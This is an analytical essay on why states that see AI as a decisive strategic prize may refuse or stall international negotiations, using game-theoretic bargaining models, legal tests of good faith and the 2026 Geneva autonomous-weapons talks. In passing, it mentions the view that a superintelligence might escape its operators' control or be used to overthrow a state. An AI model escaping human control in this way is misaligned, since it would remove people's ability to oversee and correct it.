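# How perceptions of very high strategic stakes can block good-faith international negotiation on AI

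## What counts as high strategic stakes and as negotiating in good faith

In November 2026 the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva to decide whether to open treaty talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the conference president also said that some delegations objected to the word (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). CCW members decide by consensus (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*,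 2026), so a single objection was enough to keep the word out.

The dispute illustrates a wider problem in diplomacy over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that expect AI to settle who holds power may refuse to discuss limits on it, or may attend talks with no intention of agreeing to anything. This can happen even if their expectation is mistaken. The problem is most serious for the leading developer states, those whose firms or agencies build the most capable AI (in 2026 the United States and China), because an agreement without them would leave out the most capable systems. Scholars and officials disagree about whether high stakes block negotiation, partly because they use the terms loosely.

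### Stakes, and beliefs about stakes

Strategic stakes are how much a state believes its power or survival depends on who leads in a technology. This belief is easily confused with AI's actual effect on the distribution of power and with what leaders say in public. Predicting the actual effect requires forecasting both the technology and how fast armies and economies can absorb it. Outsiders have to infer what leaders believe from budgets, export controls and the risks a government is prepared to run. Public statements are easier to collect, but they are a poor guide to what leaders believe or what AI will do. A minister may inflate the stakes to win funding, or play them down to avoid alarming a rival.

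Russia's conduct at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons does not prove that it believes the stakes are very high. Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior arms control official in the foreign ministry, said there that existing international law already covers these weapons and needs no updating, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* ("An automatic reply"). In the same article, a Russian academic defending the position worried that rules on "killer robots" might cover highly automated weapons that already exist. Campaigners told reporters that Moscow objected to letting observers into the room in order to avoid criticism over Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. None of these explanations involves a decisive prize, although a belief in very high stakes may still lie behind Russia's position.

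At the top of the scale is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival and to keep doing so. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give the name "dominance doctrine" to the view that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans in every field, will gain such an advantage. The reasoning goes in steps:

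- Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small initial gap widens.
- The leader applies the better systems to military technology. Candidates include cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to cancel nuclear deterrence, and drone swarms.
- It can then disarm its rivals at little cost, shut down their AI programmes and make its position permanent.

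A lead can meet only half of the definition. A state that is far ahead for two years and then loses its lead has had a perhaps frightening advantage, but not a decisive one. The doctrine also assumes, as Amadori and colleagues point out, that the operators of a superintelligence would stay in control of it. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" accept the fast pace but reject that assumption, so they think the winner of the race would gain nothing. Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement doctrine", under which AI takes over much human work without upsetting the military balance.

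The taxonomy is based on published statements, and those it quotes for the dominance doctrine come largely from company heads and analysts, such as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. These statements are good evidence that informed people hold the view, but weak evidence of what heads of government believe.

### Why a state may turn down a deal that would benefit it

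Relative gains are gains measured against what the rival gains, not in absolute terms. Suppose states A and B consider pooling their AI research on new medicines, and the deal would be worth 10 units to A and 6 to B. Both would be better off. B may still refuse, because it fears that A will one day use the extra 4 units against it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988:

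U = V − k(W − V)

U is the deal's value to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. The deal is worth 6 − 4k to B, which is negative when k is above 1.5.

Higher strategic stakes mean a larger k. If B thinks that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one, k is large and B can tolerate very little imbalance. With a gain of 6 and a k of 12, B can tolerate at most half a unit. A could in principle give B 2 units, leaving both with 8. But nobody can measure the benefits of AI research that precisely, so at a high enough k B cannot tell a safe deal from a dangerous one.

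The security dilemma is a different problem, and it can arise between states that have no wish to get ahead. John Herz, who coined the term in 1950, observed that the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Suppose state A trains a powerful AI system to find weak points in its own computer networks, and the same system could find weak points in state B's. B cannot know A's intentions, so it builds one too, and A takes this as confirmation that it was right to worry. Both states have then spent a great deal without becoming safer.

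Whether the two can stop depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. The invented numbers below show what A gets in each case.

| | Modest stakes | Falling behind is ruinous | Falling behind is ruinous and winning is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A races alone | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| How sure A must be that B will hold back | over 67% | over 92% | no level is enough |

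The last row follows from the others. If p is the probability that B holds back, then with modest stakes A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above two thirds. In the middle column, A still likes mutual restraint best and doesn't want to dominate anyone, but it needs to be more than 92% sure that B will hold back, because it loses so much if it holds back and B races. In the right-hand column, racing is better for A whatever B does. B knows this, so it has no reason to believe A's promises (the commitment problem).

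"High stakes" can therefore mean fear of losing or hope of winning. The difference matters for diplomacy because reassurance from B can help when A fears losing, but not when A hopes to win. The table also leaves out many things, most importantly that real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to a breach.

### Good faith in international law

The standard legal test of good-faith negotiation comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed with West Germany about how to divide the seabed. The Court told them to negotiate with a view to agreement and "not merely to go through a formal process of negotiation" (text reproduced in the legal database Trans-Lex). It also required them to make the talks "meaningful", and said that talks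 are not meaningful when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it".

The Court then applied the test to talks that the three governments had already held in 1965 and 1966. Denmark and the Netherlands were convinced that the law obliged West Germany to accept the equidistance principle, under which every point on a boundary is equally far from both coasts, and they saw no reason to depart from it. West Germany could not accept the result, because its coast curves inward and the method would have left it with much less seabed than its neighbours. The Court concluded that these talks had not met the standard and that the governments should negotiate again. It did not accuse anyone of deceit, and the Danes and the Dutch seem to have been sincere. By the same logic, a government that sincerely believes the stakes are too high to change its position on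 AI would fail the test just as a cynical one would. The Court also repeated from a 1931 opinion on railway traffic between Lithuania and Poland that a duty to negotiate is not a duty to reach agreement.

All this applies only where a duty to negotiate exists. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, asked the ICJ to declare that Chile had to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. States are free to start or end negotiations unless they have agreed to be bound, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018). The Court looks for that intention in the terms they used, the subject and the conditions of the talks. Bolivia pointed to exchanges of notes in 1950, a joint declaration by the two presidents in 1975 and an agreed agenda in 2006 that included the "maritime issue". The ICJ's *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the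 Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* records that the judges found no obligation to negotiate in any of the legal bases Bolivia put forward, despite decades of talks.

Arms control has one famous exception, Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. In the Bolivian case the Court cited this article as an example of an "obligation to achieve a precise result", which is stronger than an ordinary duty to negotiate. Even this explicit duty has not led the nuclear powers to give up their arsenals.

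No counterpart to Article VI binds the leading AI developer states. The nearest general rule, Article 33 of the UN Charter, covers disputes that endanger peace and lets the parties choose among several peaceful means of settling them. A government that declines to open talks on AI may be making a serious mistake, but it breaks no rule of this kind, and its refusal alone is not bad faith. A cautious government also has some legal reason to care about wording, because the Court looks at the terms states use. However, a conference mandate to "negotiate" would probably not have bound Russia to much.

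Good-faith negotiation, for judging AI diplomacy, means talks in which each side is willing to change its position to reach an agreement it would keep. The requirement that each side would keep the agreement goes beyond the 1969 test, because a state could make generous concessions while planning to cheat and its talks would still look "meaningful".

### Three ways of not negotiating

Open refusal means declining to negotiate on a subject at all. In 1963, for example, Chile's foreign minister announced that the country would not enter discussions that could affect national sovereignty. The announcement made Chile's position clear, though others still had to guess at the reasons for it.

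A government can also hold talks without aiming at agreement, for side effects such as delaying or looking cooperative. The idea comes from *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) by Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He pointed out that even when no agreement results, negotiating lets governments keep a channel open, gather intelligence, mislead the opponent about their plans, make propaganda and influence third parties. Iklé did not treat these effects as proof of insincerity, since they also accompany talks that both sides want to succeed. Good faith depends on whether the government would still take an acceptable agreement if one were offered.

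Talks that omit the decisive part are sincere but cover only minor matters, leaving out the capability each side thinks will decide the contest. Similarly, Chile and Bolivia discussed a special economic zone for Bolivia from 2000 to 2003, and in 2011 Chile's president offered terms that excluded any grant of sovereignty, which was what Bolivia wanted. The AI equivalent would be two governments agreeing on a hotline for accidents but never discussing limits on their most capable systems.

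Motives are hard to observe, so outsiders have to judge by conduct. Several things suggest that a government is negotiating for side effects rather than agreement: its delegates lack authority to agree, it starts procedural disputes that use up the time for substance, or it raises new objections whenever the other side meets the old ones. Some of these signs appeared in Geneva. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, according to Løvold, and The Straits Times reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the day its representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". Unnamed diplomats accused Russia, but not the United States, of acting in bad faith, according to a second-hand account in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. The accusation was about behaviour,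 since the two governments held similar positions on the main question. US delegates had also resisted a binding treaty, but they had looked for a route to consensus. Such signs can also have innocent explanations; for example, a delegate may lack instructions because ministries at home cannot agree.

Talks that omit the decisive part are harder to spot because they tend to go well. The delegates have authority, finish their texts on time and can easily pass the Court's test. A better check is to compare the agenda with what each government funds, guards and keeps secret. If the heavily funded, secret capability never comes up, or if the agreement has a carve-out (a clause exempting a subject, usually defence or national security), the talks probably omit the decisive part.

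### Four positions

Some analysts hold that refusing to negotiate is rational, because no agreement can compensate a state for giving up a decisive lead or letting a rival take one. Sceptics answer that the stakes are exaggerated because a lead in AI would be smaller, slower to convert into power or shorter-lived than the dominance doctrine implies. Others accept that the stakes are enormous but argue that states should negotiate for that very reason, since an unrestrained race could ruin both sides. A fourth group sees the real obstacle as verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. They argue that governments would accept limits if they could see that their rivals were complying.

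These positions disagree about different rows of the table. They disagree about whether racing alone would bring a prize worth 10 or only 3, and how long that prize would last. They also disagree about whether both sides racing would lead to a tolerable 2 or a disaster, how sure one government can be that another is holding back, and whether it would learn of cheating in time to respond. A question about evidence also affects all four: how far the leaders who talk about AI in these terms believe what they are saying.

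## The case that refusing to negotiate is rational when the prize looks decisive

The fullest public argument against negotiating comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. If AI research accelerates sharply enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

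Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understands superintelligence well enough to fear it also understands that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. The belief that might lead both sides to negotiate therefore also tempts each to break any agreement, and each knows that the other is tempted. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s avoided this problem because the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. In a world with no warheads, a state that ran a successful crash programme could threaten every other state without fear of nuclear retaliation. He thinks limits on AI would be as fragile as a total ban on warheads.

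He would negotiate once the United States is clearly going to win, offering China and others non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on proliferation and safety. Until then he would protect the American lead, partly for safety. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, can stop for six months to check that it can control its systems without losing its lead.

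Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, do not envisage a deal at any stage. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Their article puts the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". It gives no method for this estimate, and they say that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section in which it appears. They and Aschenbrenner also draw opposite lessons from nuclear history. Aschenbrenner thinks the only approach that has ever worked is the bargain of the nuclear age, in which countries received help with peaceful uses in exchange for not building weapons. Dodge and Hochberg call the same kind of help a discouraging precedent, because some of the technology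 and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

US officials also prioritize staying ahead, though in milder language. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recall. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era export rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. But Dodge and Hochberg also complain that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan mentions China only twice and that its November 2025 National Security Strategy focuses on economics. These documents show that the government wants to stay ahead, but they are poor evidence that it expects the winner to take everything.

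Companies and analysts make that stronger claim more often. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and an Anthropic investor pitch predicting that nobody would catch the firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University Press journal, also urges the "Free World" to win the race. Some of these advocates have money at stake. Lawfare reported in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked his dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and the case against a treaty depends on political forecasts. Still, the case does not depend on Aschenbrenner's credibility, because political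 scientists worked out most of its logic long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so in principle some settlement would always leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states still fail to reach one. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range.

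Like war, racing to build AI is a costly gamble that the two sides could avoid by agreement, so much of Fearon's reasoning carries over. Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the value of what is at stake. Suppose the prize grows to $1,000 while a fight still costs each side $20. Fighting is now worth $480 to each side, so both would accept any split that gives each of them between $480 and $520. The bargaining range is still $40 wide, but it has shrunk from 40% of the prize to 4%.

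A narrow range can disappear when both states only slightly overrate their chances of winning. If they overrate them by the same amount, the range for the $100 disappears once each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, while the range for the $1,000 disappears at 52%.

Fearon argues that two rational governments can both believe they are the favourite only if they know different things, since fully rational people with the same information would arrive at the same odds. His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. It would have liked to use this to get concessions, but the Russians had no reason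 to believe claims of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

A government whose laboratories have made a breakthrough is in much the same position as Japan. It can hardly prove that it is ahead without giving its rival clues about how to catch up. It may also want to exaggerate its progress to get better terms, or hide it so that the rival does not speed up, so the rival learns little from what it says.

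Fearon himself doubted that secret information explains most disagreements about strength. If it did, a leader who saw an opponent refuse to back down would conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in any international crisis. Overconfidence, or the difficulty of predicting what a new technology will do, may be the more common cause. In that case, some refusals that seem rational to the leaders making them rest on a mistake about the odds.

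### Promises that nobody can believe

Governments can also fail to agree when they estimate the odds correctly and identically. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers a truce to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on the other's promise to keep it. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate because anyone who is cheated can retaliate later, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot. If a lead in AI were decisive, a state that kept an agreement while its rival broke it would likewise have no later chance to retaliate.

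This commitment problem is most severe when power is shifting fast. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition under which bargaining breaks down for this reason:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what each state could secure by using its power instead of bargaining, B is the total value to be divided, and δ is the weight the states put on the future. The left side is roughly how much more State 1, whose power is growing, will be able to secure in the next period than in this one. The right side is the surplus from bargaining, which is what would be left after each state received as much as it could secure alone. When the shift in power is larger than the surplus, no promise by the rising state can keep its rival from acting first.

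Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war between them would permanently destroy a fifth of those benefits. The states are evenly matched today, but next year the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 90%.

- If they fight now, each can expect 40 a year (half of the remaining 80).
- A permanent split of 55 for the rising state and 45 for the other would therefore suit both.
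- Next year, however, the rising state could expect 72 a year from a fight. It would demand at least 72, which leaves its rival with 28.
- The declining state can see this coming, and 40 is better than 28, so it fights now.

With these numbers, if governments are patient enough that the first year matters little, a deal is possible only if the rising state's chance of winning grows by no more than 25 percentage points. A larger shift rules out a deal even though neither side has misjudged anything and neither needs to be aggressive. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future position and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

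Powell applies his condition beyond war, to coups and to politicians' efforts to shield policies from their successors. It can also cover an AI race, which is another costly way for a state to secure a share of the benefits without its rival's consent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has built it. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger and expects governments to be strongly tempted to disable a rival's computing clusters while they still can.

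There may be a way around the commitment problem. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes limit or hand over the sources of its new strength, so its rival no longer has to trust a promise. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its neighbours make gains to compensate. The equivalent for AI would be limits on chips and data centres, or shared control of them.

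Bargaining is harder when the thing being traded is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. But such bargaining can succeed. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which states hand over territory bit by bit without ever fighting, as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession shifts power sharply, as giving up the only mountain pass would. Powell calculated that if a fight would destroy a fifth of the benefits, bargaining breaks down only when a concession changes the probability of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

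The shape of AI progress matters as much as its size. If military power grows gradually with computing capacity, two governments could trade small limits and watch what happens. But if there is a threshold beyond which AI systems improve themselves rapidly, the last step before it matters more than all the earlier ones, and no government can safely concede it. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on such a threshold, so evidence about how fast leads grow and how long they last bears directly on it.

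A decisive advantage may also look like a prize that two states cannot share. Powell thinks this is the commitment problem in another form. The rivals could in principle draw lots for first place, with the same odds a race would give them, and save the resources they would spend on racing. They don't, because nobody could make the loser accept the result.

History gives less support to the most extreme version of the theory, in which moving first is such an advantage that no agreement could survive. Fearon notes that European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages usually make agreement harder by narrowing the bargaining range, and only rarely rule it out. Defenders of refusal can reply that no weapon in 1914 offered the prospect of permanent supremacy, but that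 means they have no clear precedent to cite.

Long-lasting agreements create a further problem. In a later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon distinguished between settling an agreement's terms and enforcing them. Governments that expect to deal with each other for many years have more to lose from cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But they will also have to live with its terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. A treaty to fix who may build the most powerful AI would be an extreme case, and Fearon's reasoning suggests that states would haggle over it for a very long time even if they trusted each other to comply.

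### How little optimism it takes

The choice that a government faces can be reduced to one line. It refuses an agreement if

qW + (1 − q)L > A

where q is its own estimate of its chance of winning the race, W is the value of winning, L is the value of losing and A is the value of the agreement. The left side is what the government expects from racing. To see what higher stakes do, suppose purely for illustration that the agreement is worth 10 and that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good (L = −W), with zero standing for today's position.

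| Value of winning (W) | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state refuses if it puts its chance of winning above | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Value of racing to a state that puts its chance at 52% | 0.8 | 4 | 40 |

With a modest prize, a government has to be confident of winning before it rejects the agreement. With a prize of 1,000, it only has to think it is slightly more likely to win than lose. If each government puts its own chance of winning at 51%, both refuse, even though their estimates together exceed 100% by only two percentage points. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who hold the dominance doctrine generally are not very confident that America will win, and that they treat China as a serious contender. With these numbers, their advice doesn't require much confidence in an American victory.

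The calculation uses only the government's own estimate of W, so a badly wrong forecast has the same effect on diplomacy as an accurate one.

How optimistic a government must be before it refuses also depends on L. If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, it should refuse only when it sees at least a two-thirds chance of winning, however large the prize. If losing would leave it where it is today, then with a prize of 1,000 it should refuse whenever it sees more than a 1% chance of winning. A government that mainly hopes to win will therefore refuse far more readily than one that mainly fears defeat. In his essay, Aschenbrenner appeals to both hope and fear, promising the winner complete dominance and warning that the survival of the free world is at risk.

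The calculation explains why a government would turn down an agreement, but not why it would refuse to negotiate, since it can attend talks and still say no at the end. Open refusal needs a further reason, such as a belief that the talks themselves do harm. Dodge and Hochberg's article gives one, dismissing multilateral AI frameworks as "a diversion at best" and warning that they could slow the leader down and spread its technology. A government with milder worries would do better to attend and use the talks for their side effects, and outsiders could then learn little from its attendance.

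### Leaders and followers

The argument so far has assumed that both states are in the same position, but in a real race one is usually ahead. The leader fears that an agreement would take away its advantage, while the follower fears that it would make its own inferiority permanent. Which fear is better founded depends on the design of the agreement. A shared ceiling on the power of AI systems would let the follower continue until it reached the ceiling and the lead disappeared, whereas freezing both programmes where they are would preserve the lead.

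Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth −100. The leader puts its chance of winning at 60%, and the follower puts its own at 45%. Racing is then worth 20 to the leader and −10 to the follower. If an agreement gives each of them 10, the follower accepts and the leader refuses. They could still agree on unequal terms, such as 25 for the leader and −5 for the follower, which both prefer to racing. But the follower would have to sign an agreement that left it worse off than it is today, and few governments could defend that at home.

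If the prize grows to 1,000 and the odds stay the same, racing is worth 200 to the leader and −100 to the follower. The agreement would then have to be worth at least 100 in total to satisfy both. It is worth only 20, so they can no longer divide it in a way both would accept.

This helps to explain why a follower may campaign for talks and why the leader may be suspicious of them. Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons for what they describe as China's strong preference for AI arms control. The first is that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. The second is that China intends to cheat, knowing that US courts and agencies would hold American firms to the rules. The first reason would apply to any follower. They support the second mainly with indirect evidence from China's record with trade agreements and from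 German and Soviet conduct under earlier arms treaties.

China's suspicion of the United States is just as easy to understand. Aschenbrenner would offer a deal once China knows it cannot win, and he expects China to accept because it will have no alternative. But China would then be relying on a promise of non-interference from a country that, by his own account, could destroy its armed forces without significant casualties of its own. The commitment problem makes such a promise worthless. Beijing could also have most reason to sabotage American data centres just when Washington became willing to negotiate, because in Fearon's model of preventive war, the declining state attacks when both sides agree about who is going to be stronger. Aschenbrenner mentions this danger and hopes that an early enough offer would avert it.

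### Whether an agreement is worth more when the stakes are higher

The weakest point in the case for refusal is the table's unstated assumption that the agreement is still worth 10 when the value of winning rises from 20 to 1,000. An agreement that prevents a rival from gaining a decisive advantage is surely worth more when that advantage would be greater, or when the race could end in a catastrophe for both sides.

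If losing is still as bad as winning is good, the chance of winning needed to justify refusal depends on the size of A relative to W. If the agreement is always worth a fifth of the prize, a government should refuse only when it puts its chance of winning above 60%, whether the prize is 20 or 1,000. If the agreement gains value faster than the prize does, the required chance rises with the stakes.

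W may also be smaller than a government estimates, because the government could lose power even if its state wins. Amadori and colleagues point out that the winning state might not remain stable, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could overthrow the state's political and military authorities.

Defenders of refusal reply that a treaty is worth a great deal only if the other side keeps it, and that the temptation to break it grows with the prize. Suppose an agreement that both sides keep is worth a fifth of the value of winning the race (W), but a state that complies while its rival secretly breaks out loses everything (−W). If the government is 90% sure that its rival will comply, the agreement is worth only 0.08W. At 80%, its value is negative, and even a government with only an even chance of winning the race should refuse, however large the prize. The break-even point is about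 83%, so on these numbers the argument that a treaty is hopeless requires at least a one-in-six chance that the rival would break out successfully. That chance depends largely on how soon others would detect the attempt.

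## The case that the stakes are exaggerated, and the evidence on whether a lead would be decisive

Sceptics believe a lead in AI would bring only a modest and temporary advantage, which would make the case for refusing to negotiate much weaker. Many also say that companies and politicians have persuaded governments otherwise.

### Harm from talking about a race

Talk of an AI race can do damage however capable AI turns out to be. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development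 that would encourage collaboration.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how talk of an AI race could start one. A government that declares a race and spends more on AI can set off a security dilemma, even if its rival wasn't racing before.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the V-22 Osprey aircraft as an example of how haste can compromise safety. During development, the US programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, partly because of schedule pressure. The same condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advises governments not to claim there is an AI arms race, because the claim may encourage other states to take similar shortcuts.

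Scharre also thinks the claim is false. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires comparable rivals to be raising military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace set the threshold at growth of more than 10% a year, against a normal 4 or 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that US defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

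The spending figures are now old. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 31% a year. (The request evidently covers less than the $5 billion estimate did.) But Wallace's test concerns total military spending, and AI was still a tiny part of that.

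A more serious limitation is that the definition doesn't address how much a country could gain from AI. Scharre himself notes that Europe's share of world manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, largely because of industrial technology that wasn't a weapon either. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. A government could accept everything Scharre says about arms races and still believe its survival depends on AI.

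### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than he and Cave did in 2018. He argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the strong version of the story almost entirely in the West. He thinks the real race is between mostly American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.

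Much of the evidence comes from Chinese policy. One of his co-authors, writing in Transformer, points out that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring paths to general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Chinese companies also spend much less. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known developers, raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and public offering, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

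This is good evidence about what China is doing, but weaker evidence about what it wants. Several heads of Chinese AI companies have said that they are pursuing AGI. China also has fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it makes sense for it to focus on adoption and efficiency whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence. That strategy could change if chips became plentiful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on" racing to superintelligence. By contrast, a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes a barely controlled race between the two superpowers alongside the one between companies.

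American officials don't all believe that a lead in AI would be decisive, either. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. But his AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology rather than China's. A government that mainly wants market share may still refuse limits for commercial reasons, but it might accept a deal that protected its exporters.

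### Turning an issue into a matter of survival

Talk of an AI race may affect diplomacy through what political scientists call securitization, a theory Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority declares that something threatens a community's survival. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that normal rules would forbid, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary debate. The theory describes this process and leaves open whether the threat is real.

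Securitization makes bargaining harder because negotiators normally trade one interest for another. A trade minister can accept a lower tariff on cars in return for better access for farmers, but a minister who has told the public that the nation's survival depends on AI can't easily justify trading some of that survival for anything else. Securitization also makes it easier to accuse officials who favour restraint of helping the enemy. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives criticized him for "schmoozing" with Chinese governance officials, according to Transformer.

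But survival language doesn't always prevent agreement. American and Soviet leaders described nuclear war in these terms and still signed treaties. Agreement seems to depend on whether the threat is the rival or a danger both sides share, and in the race story, the threat is China.

Some people who tell this story profit from it. Transformer's article reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Companies also use the same story to argue for opposite policies.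 Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

These interests are a reason to check the claims more carefully, but they don't make the claims false. The critics have ties of their own. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also backed research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls, and it partly funded Scharre's article.

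There is little direct evidence that talk of an AI race lowers support for international agreements. A good test would be to tell some officials that two countries are racing to develop AI, tell others only that both are developing it, and ask both groups whether they support the same draft treaty. No known survey, experiment or wargame has done this, though one may exist.

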